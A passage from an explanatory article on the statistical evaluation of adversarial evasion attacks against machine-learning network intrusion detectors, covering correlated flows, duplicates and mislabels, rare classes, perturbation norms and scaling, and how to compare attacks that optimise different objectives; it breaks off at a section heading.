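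Readers can't run the paired test if a paper reports only 62% and 60%. They need the four counts in the table or, better, the outcome of each attack on each flow. A small difference may not matter to an operator even if it is statistically clear. Here, the advantage could be as small as a third of a percentage point.

### Flows from the same session

All the calculations so far assume that the outcomes on different flows are independent. Traffic often violates this assumption. A port scan sends similar probes to many ports, and a password-guessing tool repeatedly opens the same kind of connection. If an attack on the detector disguises one of these flows, it will probably disguise the others.

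The within-session correlation, written ρ, measures how similar the outcomes are. It is 0 if flows from the same session are no more alike than flows from different sessions, and 1 if they always have the same outcome. For *n* flows in sessions of *m* flows each:

**effective number of flows** = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × ρ)

With 1,000 flows from 10 sessions, *m* is 100. If ρ is 0.5, the effective number of flows is 1,000 / 50.5, or about 20. For an observed success rate of 40%, the margin of error grows from about 3 percentage points to about 22.

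Adding more flows from the same sessions hardly helps.

| Sessions | Flows per session | Total flows | Effective number (ρ = 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 18 |
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 20 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 100,000 | 20 |
| 100 | 10 | 1,000 | 182 |

An experimenter with computing time for 1,000 attacks should therefore spread them over as many sessions as possible. Benign traffic can have the same problem. Catillo, Pecchia and Villano (2023) note in *Machine Learning on Public Intrusion Datasets* that the normal traffic in CICIDS2017 simulates the behaviour of 25 users. If each user's flows resemble each other, a test of induced false alarms on 100,000 benign flows still covers only 25 patterns of behaviour.

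This problem affects McNemar's test too. Suppose the 1,000 flows in the paired example came from 10 sessions of 100, and the 20 extra flows that A broke all came from one session, with no net difference between A and B in the other nine. A *t*-test on the ten session-level differences then gives a statistic of exactly 1, but significance at the 5% level requires about 2.3. A may be better only against that one session. Another way to handle the problem is to resample whole sessions instead of single flows when calculating a confidence interval.

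Both methods require knowing which flows belong together. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) keeps flows from the same experiment together when splitting data into training and test sets, to prevent leakage between them. It rejects versions of the common datasets that merge all flows into one file without preserving time boundaries. Those files would also be a poor basis for session-level intervals.

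### Duplicates and wrong labels

Exact duplicates are the extreme case of similar flows. An attack with no random step always has the same outcome on identical feature vectors. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026) examined 46.8 million rows of traffic from Internet of Things devices and found only 21.1 million distinct feature vectors, with the other 54.8% of rows being repeats. *Candidate Comparability Before Promotion* (2026) cites similar findings of duplication, and of overlap between training and test data, for three other common datasets (CICIDS2017, UNSW-NB15 and ToN-IoT).

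Suppose a test set has 1,000 rows, of which 500 share one feature vector and the other 500 are all distinct. An attack that breaks the repeated vector and 100 of the others succeeds on 60% of the rows but about 20% of the distinct vectors. A flow that occurs often in real traffic arguably deserves more weight, but repeats in a public dataset may only reflect how long somebody left an attack tool running. Reporting both rates avoids having to decide whether to remove duplicates.

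Duplicates can also put the same vector in both training and test data. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* warns that a random split by rows could make detection look better than it is. The effect on an attack's success rate is harder to predict. The detector may be unusually confident about flows it was trained on, which would make them harder to disguise, but it may also have fitted them so closely that a small change is enough to evade detection.

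Wrong labels cause a different kind of error. Catillo and colleagues warn that labelling flows by the attack timetable can mark harmless background traffic between the attacker and the victim as malicious. Suppose 50 of 1,000 "malicious" flows are really benign and the detector correctly raises no alarm on them. If an attack makes the detector miss 40 of the other 950, the miss rate afterwards is 9%, more than half of it due to the wrong labels. Counting only the flows detected before the attack excludes these 50, but keeps any mislabelled flows that did raise an alarm. A confidence interval doesn't account for either problem.

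*Beyond Detection Accuracy* found 905 feature vectors that appeared with both a benign and a malicious label. These label errors mean the detector will be wrong on at least one copy of each vector, whichever class it predicts.

The program that extracts the flows can introduce its own errors. *Network Intrusion Datasets* (2025), a survey, lists faults that users reported in the Canadian Institute for Cybersecurity's datasets, including duplicated packets, incorrectly constructed flows and inconsistent timestamps. Catillo and colleagues write that researchers used CICIDS2017 "blindly" for about five years before several studies found major bugs in CICFlowMeter. They add that the tool's timeout setting, which can cut one connection into several flows, is often undocumented. *ST-GAT* (2026) notes labelling and extraction errors in the 2018 dataset, and redundant records in the older KDD Cup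 1999 and NSL-KDD datasets.

Several corrected versions of CICIDS2017 exist, so the dataset's name alone no longer identifies the samples. *An Empirical Evaluation of Validation Practices for Machine Learning-Based Network Intrusion Detection* lists 78 features for the original and 91 for one corrected version. An attack that may change every feature can therefore change 13 more in that corrected version, even if the underlying packets are the same.

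### Rare intrusions

A random draw from a public dataset consists mostly of whichever type of attack produced the most flows. According to Catillo and colleagues, the original CICIDS2017 has 230,124 records of Hulk, a denial-of-service tool, 652 of cross-site scripting (planting malicious code in web pages) and 11 of Heartbleed, an attack on a flaw in encryption software. A random sample of 1,000 records from these three classes would contain about three of cross-site scripting and probably none of Heartbleed.

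They illustrate the effect on overall rates with two hypothetical detectors and 10,000 malicious records: 9,900 of class A, 50 of class B and 50 of class C. The first detects every record in A but none in B or C. The second detects 9,800 of the records in A and all of those in B and C. Both have an overall detection rate of 99%. Similarly, an evasion rate of 1% could mean that an attack hides a few flows of the most common class or every flow of two rarer ones.

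Reporting a rate for each class solves this only if the classes are large enough. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) uses a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 (also written CICIDS2017) and removes exact duplicates and flows with conflicting labels. This leaves only 104 distinct web-attack flows, 32 of them in the test set. The study leaves out Heartbleed (11 flows) and infiltration (36 flows).

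| Kind of intrusion | Distinct flows | Test flows | Upper limit if no attack succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | 171,634 | 5,000 | 0.08% |
| Distributed denial of service | 95,144 | 5,000 | 0.08% |
| Port scan | 7,695 | 2,309 | 0.2% |
| Password guessing | 6,933 | 2,080 | 0.2% |
| Botnet | 736 | 221 | 1.7% |
| Web attack | 104 | 32 | 10.7% |

The last column gives the upper Wilson limit, assuming the flows are independent. Even if an attack failed on all 32 web-attack flows, its true success rate could be over 10%. If it succeeded on 16 of them, the interval would run from about 34% to 66%. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the flows may come from only a few sessions.

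Limiting the large classes, as this study does, gives the small ones more weight in any pooled rate. If an attack disguises 5% of the denial-of-service flows and 60% of the password-guessing flows, the pooled rate for the two classes is about 21% with the study's test counts, but about 7% with the counts of distinct flows. Neither mix necessarily matches an operator's traffic. A paper that reports a pooled rate should state the mix, so that readers can apply their own weights to the class rates.

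Testing many classes also produces chance findings. At the 5% significance level, 20 independent comparisons will produce one "significant" difference on average, even if the attacks are equally good in every class. Choosing the main comparison in advance, or using a stricter level for each test, reduces this risk.

### Repeated training

Neural network training starts from random values and usually shuffles the data, and a number called the seed determines these random choices. Training the same design with a different seed produces a different model, and an attack may work better on one than on another. A confidence interval based on the flows alone describes one trained model, so it doesn't cover this variation.

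The table shows invented success rates for two attacks on five models that differ only in their seed, with the same 1,000 flows each time.

| Seed | Attack A | Attack B | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 27% | 3 |
| 2 | 38% | 36% | 2 |
| 3 | 41% | 38% | 3 |
| 4 | 47% | 45% | 2 |
| 5 | 54% | 51% | 3 |
| **Average** | **42%** | **39.4%** | **2.6** |

For attack A, an interval based on the five models' success rates runs from about 31% to 53%. Pooling the 5,000 outcomes would give a margin of error of about 1.4 percentage points, but the rates vary far more than that between models, so the wider interval is a better guide to what would happen if somebody trained the detector again.

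The comparison between the attacks is much more precise because both ran on the same five models. The interval for the difference is about 1.9 to 3.3 points. If attack A had run only on the model with seed 1 and attack B only on the model with seed 5, B would have appeared 21 points better.

Attacks can also depend on a random seed. PGD, for example, starts from a random point, so repeating it on the same model and flows may give a different success rate. Varying the training seed and the attack seed one at a time, on the same flows, shows how much of the spread in success rates comes from each.

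## How should the size of a change to traffic features be measured?

A comparison of attacks on the same flows and models is fair only if the attacks are also allowed to make changes of the same size. Giving each attack a perturbation budget of 0.3 does not guarantee this, because the changes that budget allows depend on the norm and on how the features are scaled.

### What each norm captures

The L1 and L2 norms both combine the sizes of all the changes, but L2 gives more weight to large ones. Ten changes of 0.1 and one change of 1 both have an L1 norm of 1, while their L2 norms are about 0.32 and 1.

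*Generating Practical Adversarial Network Traffic Flows Using NIDSGAN* (2022) compares L∞ and L2 budgets of 0.3 for a detector with 123 features. Under L∞, an attack may move all 123 features by 0.3, which gives an L2 norm of about 3.3. Under L2, it may move one feature by 0.3, or 30 features by about 0.055 each. The paper prefers L2, partly because a very large change to one feature could produce an invalid value or stop the intrusion from working. But both budgets let a single feature move by up to 0.3, and they differ in how many features can move that far at once.

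Others favour L0. Clements and colleagues suggest that it may suit network security best. Sheatsley, Hoak and colleagues (2021) support this view in *On the Robustness of Domain Constraints*. They argue that distances across unlike features, such as seconds and packet counts, have no meaningful interpretation, and that knowing which features an attacker can change is more informative than knowing how far the attacker can push all of them. L0 also stays the same when an experimenter rescales the features.

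For features that can only be 0 or 1, the case for L0 is clear. *Effectiveness of Adversarial Examples and Defenses for Malware Classification* (2019) points out that the L∞ norm is 1 whenever any feature changes. The L1 norm equals L0, and the L2 norm is the square root of L0, so neither adds any information.

L0 ignores how far a feature moves. In Clements and colleagues' test on Kitsune, one elastic net attack changed only about 1.2 features per sample on average, but the largest change averaged about 4.5 times the feature's range in training. An L0 budget of 2 would have allowed most of these changes.

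L0 also counts statistics rather than actions on the network. Suppose an attacker adds one 100-byte forward packet to the example flow from the first section without changing its 2-second duration.

| Statistic | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Forward packets | 6 | 7 |
| Forward bytes | 321 | 421 |
| Mean forward packet size (bytes) | 53.5 | 60.1 |
| Packets per second | 7.5 | 8 |
| Bytes per second | 386 | 436 |

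Adding one packet to a flow changes five features, giving an L0 norm of 5, and would probably change more in a detector that uses 80 features. An attack that edited only the mean packet size would have an L0 norm of 1, but no real flow could have the resulting feature values. A low L0 norm can therefore be a sign that the change is impossible.

L0 is useful alongside other norms but is a poor perturbation budget on its own. Carlini and colleagues ask researchers to justify any norm bound they choose, and for traffic this means expressing the bound in packets, bytes and seconds.

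### Checking the norms against each other

For a perturbation that changes *k* features, the norms must satisfy:

**L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 ≤ √*k* × L2 ≤ *k* × L∞**

The first inequality holds because the square of the largest change is one of the terms that L2 adds up. The second holds because squaring the L1 norm gives the same squares plus products that can't be negative. The third holds because, for a given L2 norm, L1 is largest when all *k* changes have the same size. The last holds because none of the *k* squares can exceed the square of the largest change.

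For the earlier perturbation of (0.2, 0, −0.1, 0.2, 0), which changes three features, the chain is 0.2 ≤ 0.3 ≤ 0.5 ≤ 0.52 ≤ 0.6.

These limits help find errors. If a paper reports an L∞ norm of 0.2 and an L2 norm of 0.15 for the same perturbation, at least one number is wrong. If an attack with an L∞ budget of 0.1 on 25 features produces an L2 norm of 0.7, it has exceeded its budget, since the maximum is 0.1 × √25 = 0.5. The cause might be a bug in the attack or a norm calculated on differently scaled features.

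Papers usually report averages over many samples. L∞ ≤ L2 ≤ L1 still holds for averages over the same samples, but the inequalities containing *k* can fail if *k* is also an average. Suppose an attack changes one feature of the first sample by 0.1 and nine features of the second by 0.5 each. The averages are 5 for L0, 2.3 for L1 and 0.8 for L2. With *k* = 5, √*k* × L2 is only about 1.8, which is less than the L1 of 2.3, even though all three averages are correct. Setting *k* to the total number of features that the attack could change avoids this problem. With nine such features, the limit on L1 is √9 × 0.8 = 2.4.

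### The same bytes on different scales

Min-max scaling divides a change by the feature's training range, while z-score scaling divides it by the feature's standard deviation. The table applies both to the earlier example, using the same ranges and invented standard deviations of 2 seconds, 1 packet and 200 bytes.

| | Raw change | Min-max | Z-score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duration | +2 seconds | +0.2 | +1.0 |
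| Backward packets | −2 | −0.1 | −2.0 |
| Forward bytes | +200 | +0.2 | +1.0 |
| **L0** | | 3 | 3 |
| **L1** | | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| **L2** | | 0.3 | 2.45 |
| **L∞** | | 0.2 | 2.0 |

The L2 norm is about eight times as large under z-score scaling as under min-max scaling. The change in packet count also moves from the smallest of the three to the largest, so no single factor converts one budget into the other. This affects published comparisons, because *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness in Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) uses z-scores for its 42 features, while Li uses min-max scaling.

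In Li's experiments, a budget of 0.05 allows each feature to change by up to 5% of its training range. For a byte count with a range of about 100,000, that is about 5,000 bytes. Li considers budgets below 0.15 plausible for most flow statistics, but even 5,000 extra bytes would raise the example flow's forward byte count from 321 to 5,321, about 17 times the original.

A logarithmic scale measures relative changes instead. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* takes the logarithm of one plus each feature's absolute value, keeps the original sign, and standardises the result. For the median modifiable feature, a budget of 0.05 lets an attack multiply one plus the absolute value by 1.18. At the study's largest budget, 0.5, the factor is about 5. On this scale, adding 200 bytes to a flow of 321 bytes changes a feature with the median spread by about 0.15, but adding them to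 a flow of 10,000 bytes changes it by only 0.006.

Min-max scaling is particularly sensitive to extreme values. If byte counts in training run from 0 to 1,000, a budget of 0.05 is 50 bytes. One more training flow of 1,000,000 bytes raises it to 50,000 bytes. With 100,000 training flows and a standard deviation of 200 bytes, the same outlier would raise a z-score budget of 0.05 from 10 bytes to about 160. A paper should therefore publish the scaling constants, not just the name of the method.

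The scaling constants should come from the training data alone, as in *BGA* (2026), a study of encrypted traffic. Min-max scaling guarantees values between 0 and 1 only for the training data, though the paper describes it as bounding the values to that range. If byte counts in training ranged from 0 to 1,000, a test flow with 3,000 bytes has a scaled value of 3. Clements and colleagues note that many malicious inputs fell outside the usual range because Kitsune's scaling constants came from benign traffic.

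Such values cause trouble if an attack program clips its output to the range from 0 to 1. Clipping would move the 3,000-byte flow by 2.0 even if the attack changed nothing, so the program could exceed almost any budget and might record a success caused by the clipping.

### Categories, whole numbers and fixed features

Models take numeric input, so experimenters often use one-hot encoding, which turns a categorical feature such as the protocol into several columns, with a 1 in the column for the actual category and 0 in the others. Switching from TCP to UDP then changes (1, 0, 0) to (0, 1, 0). This change has an L0 norm of 2, an L1 norm of 2, an L2 norm of about 1.41 and an L∞ norm of 1. The attacker changed one property, and no smaller change of category is possible.

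He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, object that this large, fixed distance forces an attack either to barely change categories or to use a budget far too large for numerical features. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024), however, uses L2 as a suitable measure for both kinds of feature, with a budget of 0.5. If the categories are encoded as one-hot columns of 0s and 1s, that budget rules out every change of category.

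One alternative is Gower's distance, which averages a score for each feature. A categorical feature scores 0 if it is unchanged and 1 if it has changed, and a numerical feature scores its change divided by its range. In a flow with six features, changing only the protocol and the byte count, the latter by 0.2 of its range, gives a distance of (1 + 0.2) / 6 = 0.2. This avoids counting a change of category twice, but it is still arbitrary to treat a change of protocol as equal to a change across the whole range of bytes.

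Rounding to whole numbers creates a similar but smaller problem. With a range of 20 packets, a budget of 0.02 allows a change of 0.4 packets, which rounds to no change. A budget of 0.04 allows 0.8 packets, which rounds to one packet, or 0.05, and exceeds the budget. Researchers should measure the perturbation and check the detector's classification after rounding.

An attacker can't change some features, and others change only when the features they depend on do. *Probabilistic Robustness-driven Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Explainability* (2026) divides the features of a public traffic dataset into those the attack modifies, those it recalculates from the modified ones, and those it leaves alone. It then shrinks the whole perturbation to fit an L2 budget. Shrinking preserves sums, such as total bytes, but can break ratios, such as bytes per packet, so the recalculated features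 may no longer match the modified ones.

Fixed features also tighten the limits on the norms. In *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, attacks can modify 42 features, so with an L∞ budget of 0.05, the L2 norm can't exceed 0.05 × √42, or about 0.32, however many other features the detector uses.

### Measures for tabular data

Flow features form a table with one row per flow, so research on other tabular data may help. *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2024) proposes four numerical measures of how noticeable a change is. Here *x* is the original sample, *x′* is the altered one, *V* is the covariance matrix of the data (which records how features vary together), and σᵢ is the standard deviation of feature *i*.

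| Measure | Formula | What it captures |
|---|---|---|
| Proximity | ‖*x′* − *x*‖, usually in L2 or L∞ | Distance from the original |
| Sparsity | Number of features with *x′*ᵢ ≠ *x*ᵢ | L0, so a lower value means a sparser change |
| Deviation | √[(*x′* − *x*) *V*⁻¹ (*x′* − *x*)ᵀ] | Distance adjusted for how features vary together |
| Sensitivity | Sum of \|*x′*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ\| / σᵢ over numerical features | Changes to features that normally vary little |

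Sensitivity is the L1 norm under z-score scaling, so it is 4.0 for the perturbation in the scaling example. Deviation, also called the Mahalanobis distance, accounts for correlations between features, which the norms ignore. Suppose packet and byte counts both have a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Raising both by 1 has the same L2 norm, 1.41, as raising one by 1 and lowering the other by 1. The deviation is about 1.0 in the first case and 4.5 in the second, because packet and byte counts usually rise together.

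Deviation cannot be calculated in this form if *V* has no inverse, which happens when, for example, total bytes always equal forward bytes plus backward bytes. The experimenter then has to remove the redundant feature or use a substitute for the inverse, and should state which.

The study also lists three properties that require knowledge of the subject: fixed features should not change, values should stay feasible, and related features should stay consistent. The attacks did not reliably preserve these properties. In one case, an attack changed a person's age from 80 to 18 but left the age group at "Greater than 45".

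### What the tabular benchmarks found

The 2024 study tested five attacks on three models and five datasets, none of which contained network traffic. FGSM and PGD are fixed-budget attacks, which search for the perturbation that causes the most error within a set size limit. The other three are minimum-norm attacks, which search for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's classification. They include the Carlini-Wagner attack and DeepFool, which repeatedly approximates the model's decision boundary as flat and steps across it.

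FGSM, PGD and DeepFool had similar success rates. For logistic regression on Adult, a set of census records, FGSM's rate was 84.95%, close to the model's clean accuracy of 85.26%. The two figures were also close on the other datasets. An attack that reversed nearly every prediction would produce this match, because it would also correct the model's errors. The attack was probably close to 100% successful on the samples that the model had classified correctly.

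He et al. conclude that the minimum-norm attacks generally made less noticeable changes, but there were exceptions. Against logistic regression on breast cancer data, DeepFool had an average L2 distance of 1.70, larger than FGSM's 1.53 and Carlini-Wagner's 0.44, although it is designed to find the smallest perturbation.

*TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), the larger follow-up, covers five attacks (FGSM, the basic iterative method, PGD, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner), four models and eleven datasets. The models are logistic regression, a standard neural network and two transformers, which are networks that learn how features relate to one another. All numerical features use min-max scaling, and categories use one-hot encoding.

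The three fixed-budget attacks succeeded most consistently. Carlini-Wagner sometimes did barely better than random noise. The minimum-norm attacks usually made smaller changes, as the ranges across models show.

| Measure and data | FGSM, basic iterative method, PGD | DeepFool | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2 distance, Adult | Mostly 0.64–1.96, up to 4.42 | 0.30–0.41 | 0.00–0.13 |
| Outliers by deviation, Adult | About 100% | 20–46% | 14–34% |
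| Outliers by deviation, Electricity | 60–88% | 12–39% | 2–9% |

On most of the purely numerical datasets, the fixed-budget attacks changed about 80–100% of the features, while DeepFool typically changed 17–80%. Sensitivity varied too much between datasets to rank the attacks overall, although it was usually lowest for Carlini-Wagner.

The paper gives a standard L∞ budget of 0.3 for the fixed-budget attacks, but at least one of its reported distances is too large for that budget. Adult has 105 columns after encoding, so a budget of 0.3 limits the L2 distance to 0.3 × √105, or about 3.07. PGD's average L2 distance against the standard neural network was 4.42. The appendix lists a budget of 1 for PGD on this model and dataset, which would allow that distance. The distances therefore seem to come from budgets chosen separately for each attack, model and dataset.

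This undermines some of the comparisons. On the breast cancer data, PGD's distance against one transformer was 2.11, and the basic iterative method's was 0.34. He and colleagues attribute the gap to how PGD searches, but the appendix lists a budget of 1 for PGD and 0.1 for the basic iterative method.

PGD also changed about half of the categorical columns, while FGSM and the basic iterative method changed almost none in the neural networks. PGD's random starting point is a likelier explanation than its projection step, which the paper credits. Half of the random changes to a column containing 0 or 1 push the value outside the allowed range, and clipping then reverses them. The other half leave values such as 0.4, which don't correspond to any category.

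The sensitivity values don't match their formula either. A feature limited to values from 0 to 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so sensitivity must be at least twice the L1 norm, and therefore at least twice the L2 norm. In the 2024 study, FGSM's L2 distance against logistic regression on the breast cancer data is 1.53, so the sensitivity should be at least 3.05, but the reported value is 1.99. Averaging over the 30 features instead of summing would explain the low value, and the benchmark's values show the same pattern.

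Some of the smallest distances come from failed attacks. The Carlini-Wagner attack had an average distance of zero against logistic regression on one dataset, and a perturbation of zero can't change a classification. The 2024 study limited this problem by excluding combinations with success rates below 30%. It also found that successful minimum-norm attacks tended to make larger changes than failed ones, so including failures understates the change an attack needs to succeed.

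*TabAttackBench* combines the four measures into one score with a harmonic mean and ranks DeepFool as the best balance between success and subtlety. Low values are good on all four measures, and a harmonic mean depends mostly on the lowest value, so an attack that does very well on one measure can get a good score despite doing poorly on the other three. For example, normalised values of 0.01, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9 have a harmonic mean of about 0.04 but an arithmetic mean of 0.68.

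### How much carries over to traffic?

The norms are calculated the same way for any feature vector. Sign-based attacks such as FGSM also tend to change many features at once on any dataset, because they move every feature with a nonzero gradient by the same amount. The percentages generalize much less well to other datasets. Even within the benchmark, DeepFool and Carlini-Wagner produced outlier rates of 67–93% on the breast cancer data, far above their rates on Electricity.

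None of the eleven datasets contains network traffic, which may have many more dependencies between features. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* uses a botnet traffic dataset with 360 linear constraints, compared with 30 for its credit-scoring data and 14 for its phishing data. *TabularBench* (2024) also includes this botnet dataset, so both papers are closer to intrusion detection than a benchmark of census records and wine ratings is.

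Low sparsity is a sensible goal when a person might notice altered entries in a loan application, but a consistent change to traffic often has to alter many statistics. Deviation is more relevant, particularly to anomaly detectors, provided it measures distance from the right data. The printed formula compares the altered sample with its original, so a malicious flow changed to resemble ordinary traffic could have a high deviation even though an anomaly detector would be less likely to flag it. Distance from benign traffic would be more informative for evasion.

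He, Stevens and colleagues propose a related measure, the In-Distribution Success Rate, based on the share of adversarial examples that remain statistically indistinguishable from the input data. Applying it to evasions would require benign traffic as the reference, and it still wouldn't show whether the intrusion works. A table of the median and largest changes in packets, bytes and seconds would at least let a network engineer judge what the attacker had to do.

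## How can attacks that optimise different things be compared?

Two attacks can optimise different things even when they run on the same flows with the same features and scaling. FGSM searches for the most damaging change within a fixed limit, while the Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that alters the detector's classification. They also measure the size of the change in different norms. An experimenter has to express both results in the same terms before comparing them.

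### What each attack optimises

The table gives the optimisation problem that each of five common attacks solves, at least approximately. Here *x* is the original feature vector, *y* is its correct label, δ is the perturbation and ε is the perturbation budget. The penalty *f* falls to zero when the detector misclassifies the input.

| Attack | Objective | Plain reading |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Largest loss(*x* + δ, *y*) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, in one step | Most error from moving each feature by at most ε, judged from a single gradient |
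| PGD | Largest loss(*x* + δ, *y*) with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε, in many steps | The same problem, with a more careful search |
| JSMA | Smallest ‖δ‖₀ that gives a wrong verdict | Fewest features changed |
| Carlini-Wagner | Smallest ‖δ‖₂² + *c* × *f*(*x* + δ) | Shortest straight-line distance |
| Elastic net | Smallest ‖δ‖₂² + β‖δ‖₁ + *c* × *f*(*x* + δ) | Short distance, with an extra charge for the total change |

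FGSM takes its direction from the gradient, a list of how fast the loss rises as each feature increases:

***x′*** **=** ***x*** **+ ε × sign(gradient of the loss at** ***x*****)**

If the gradient is (0.5, −2, 0.1) and ε is 0.1, the FGSM perturbation is (0.1, −0.1, 0.1). The second feature affects the loss 20 times as strongly as the third, but both move equally far. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that FGSM is designed to be fast, not to find the smallest possible perturbation.

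PGD recalculates the gradient before each of its smaller steps. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017) uses the same search during training. An inner step looks for the perturbation with the largest loss, and an outer step adjusts the model to reduce that loss. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) notes that the search is heuristic, so PGD can miss the true maximum.

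JSMA chooses which features to change using the Jacobian, a table of how fast each of the model's outputs changes with each feature, and recalculates the table after every change. This keeps the number of changed features low but doesn't guarantee the minimum. *Adversarial Examples* (2017), a survey, cites a success rate of 97% with changes to 4.02% of the input features per sample. On a detector with 80 features, that would be about three features.

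The penalty in the Carlini-Wagner attack comes from the model's raw outputs, before the model converts them into probabilities. Applied to an evasion, the formula in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* becomes:

***f*****(*****x′*****) = max(malicious output − benign output, −κ)**

With κ at 0, the penalty reaches zero once the benign output is as high as the malicious one. The constant *c* sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. If *c* is too small, the search returns a perturbation too small to change the detector's verdict, and if it is too large, the perturbation may be larger than necessary. The usual remedy is to try several values of *c* and keep the smallest successful perturbation.

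This version of the penalty assumes a detection threshold of 0.5, at which a two-class detector's outputs are equal. If the detector raises alarms only above 0.7, a flow already passes as benign when its malicious output exceeds its benign output by just under 0.85, so the attack moves the flow further than necessary. If the threshold is 0.3, the attack stops too early and fails. The experimenter has to shift the penalty to match the threshold, or the distances won't apply to the detector being tested.

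Raising κ above zero makes the wrong verdict more confident but requires a larger perturbation, so distances from runs with different values of κ are not comparable. The higher confidence helps in transfer attacks. Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2017), who introduced the elastic net attack in *EAD*, computed examples on one network that classified handwritten digits and replayed them against a defended one. Few examples worked at a κ of 0, but the success rate rose to nearly 88% for the Carlini-Wagner attack at a κ of 40 and nearly 99% for the elastic net attack at a κ of 50.

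With β at 0, the elastic net attack has the same objective as Carlini-Wagner. After each step, it restores the original value of any feature that has moved by β or less and moves the others back by β. With a β of 0.05, a change of (0.2, 0.03, −0.1) becomes (0.15, 0, −0.05). A larger β gives a smaller L1 norm but usually larger L2 and L∞ norms. The attack passes through many successful points and can keep either the one with the lowest combined penalty or the one with the lowest L1 norm. On the handwritten digits, switching from the first option to the second was enough to lower the average L1 norm from 17.4 to 14.11.

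### Fixed budgets and smallest changes

The first two attacks in the table are fixed-budget attacks and the other three are minimum-norm attacks. A fixed-budget attack does not minimise distance within its budget. If FGSM moves all 80 features of a flow by 0.1, the L2 norm is 0.1 × √80, or about 0.89, whether the flow was easy or hard to disguise. That number reflects the experimenter's choice of ε, so reporting it as the distance the attack needed would be a mistake. A minimum-norm attack stops just past the detection threshold, and its success rate means little without a limit on the distance.

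*Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* converts between minimum-norm and fixed-budget results. For a minimum-norm attack, it counts any perturbation above the budget as a failure. For a fixed-budget attack, it searches for the smallest budget at which the attack succeeds on each sample. A binary search for this budget halves the interval at each step, so after a success at 0.8 it tries 0.4, then 0.2 if that succeeds or 0.6 if it fails.

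The binary search assumes that an attack that succeeds at one budget also succeeds at every larger one. That holds for a perfect attack, but FGSM can succeed at a budget of 0.1 and fail at 0.3 because it overshoots. The search may then miss the smaller budget, so it is safer to try a grid of budgets first.

### Success without a limit

A success rate of 100% does not measure an attack's strength if the attack is allowed to make changes of any size. For example, an experimenter could replace each malicious feature vector with a copy of a benign one that the detector accepts. This always evades the detector and needs no gradient, but the result is the benign flow rather than a modified malicious one.

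Carlini and colleagues recommend reporting the distance instead of the success rate for unbounded attacks. Researchers can instead set a limit after running the attack, state it, and count larger perturbations as failures. Without a limit, a success rate below 100% usually means that something is wrong with the attack.

### Each attack does best in its own norm

A linear detector with two features shows why the choice of norm can decide a comparison. Suppose the weights are 4 and 3, and a flow scores 1 above the detection threshold. Each of the following reductions in the feature values lowers the score by 1.

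| Reduction in the two features | L0 | L1 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.143, 0.143), the smallest in L∞ | 2 | 0.286 | 0.202 | **0.143** |
| (0.16, 0.12), the smallest in L2 | 2 | 0.28 | **0.2** | 0.16 |
| (0.25, 0), the smallest in L0 and L1 | **1** | **0.25** | 0.25 | 0.25 |

An L∞ budget of 0.15 allows only the first change, an L2 budget of 0.2 only the second, and an L1 budget of 0.26 only the third. Judging all three attacks by the L2 budget would give success rates of 0%, 100% and 0%, even though each attack solved its own optimisation problem perfectly.

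Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on 1,000 images of handwritten digits. The attacks in the table all had a success rate of 100%, so only the distances distinguish them.

| Attack | Average L1 | Average L2 | Average L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elastic net (keeping the smallest L1) | **14.11** | 2.211 | 0.768 |
| Carlini-Wagner | 22.46 | **1.972** | 0.514 |
| Basic iterative method (L∞ version) | 71.39 | 3.472 | **0.227** |

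The elastic net attack needs changes about a fifth as large as those of the basic iterative method when measured by L1, but more than three times as large when measured by L∞.

A component of an attack can also suit one norm but not another. In *The Space of Adversarial Strategies*, Sheatsley, Pauley and colleagues (2022) built 576 attacks by recombining components of known ones. In their tests on handwritten digits, a random starting point, which is standard in PGD, made attacks with an L0 objective ineffective. It changed so many features that it used up most of the L0 budget before the search began.

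It is fair to judge an attack in a norm it wasn't designed to minimise if the stated threat model uses that norm. If an attacker may change a flow by at most 0.2 in L2, every attack has to meet that limit. If FGSM then fails, it is a poor tool for this attacker, but the failure doesn't show that FGSM is weak under an L∞ limit or that the detector is robust under the L2 limit. Carlini and colleagues apply the same rule to critics of a defence. If a defence claims to resist L2 changes of up to 1.5, only an adversarial example within that distance refutes the claim. An example that is small in another norm may still be worth publishing, since it can show that the claim has little practical value.

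Averaging over norms doesn't help, because the average describes no attacker. Take two detectors and a separate budget for each norm:

| | L0 budget | L2 budget | L∞ budget | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate on detector X | 0% | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| Success rate on detector Y | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |

No attacker limited to one of these budgets has a 30% success rate against X, and an attacker who can choose among the three succeeds at least 90% of the time. DeepSec's rankings had this problem, among others. If the attacker must stay within all three budgets at once, the experimenter needs to run an attack that enforces all three, because its success rate can't be calculated from the success rates of the three separate attacks.

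Averaging the distances is no better. The perturbation of the example flow in the first section had norms of 3 (L0), 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which average to 1. Three quarters of that average comes from L0 because L0 counts features, while the other norms measure changes as fractions of a feature's range.

### Two attacks on five flows

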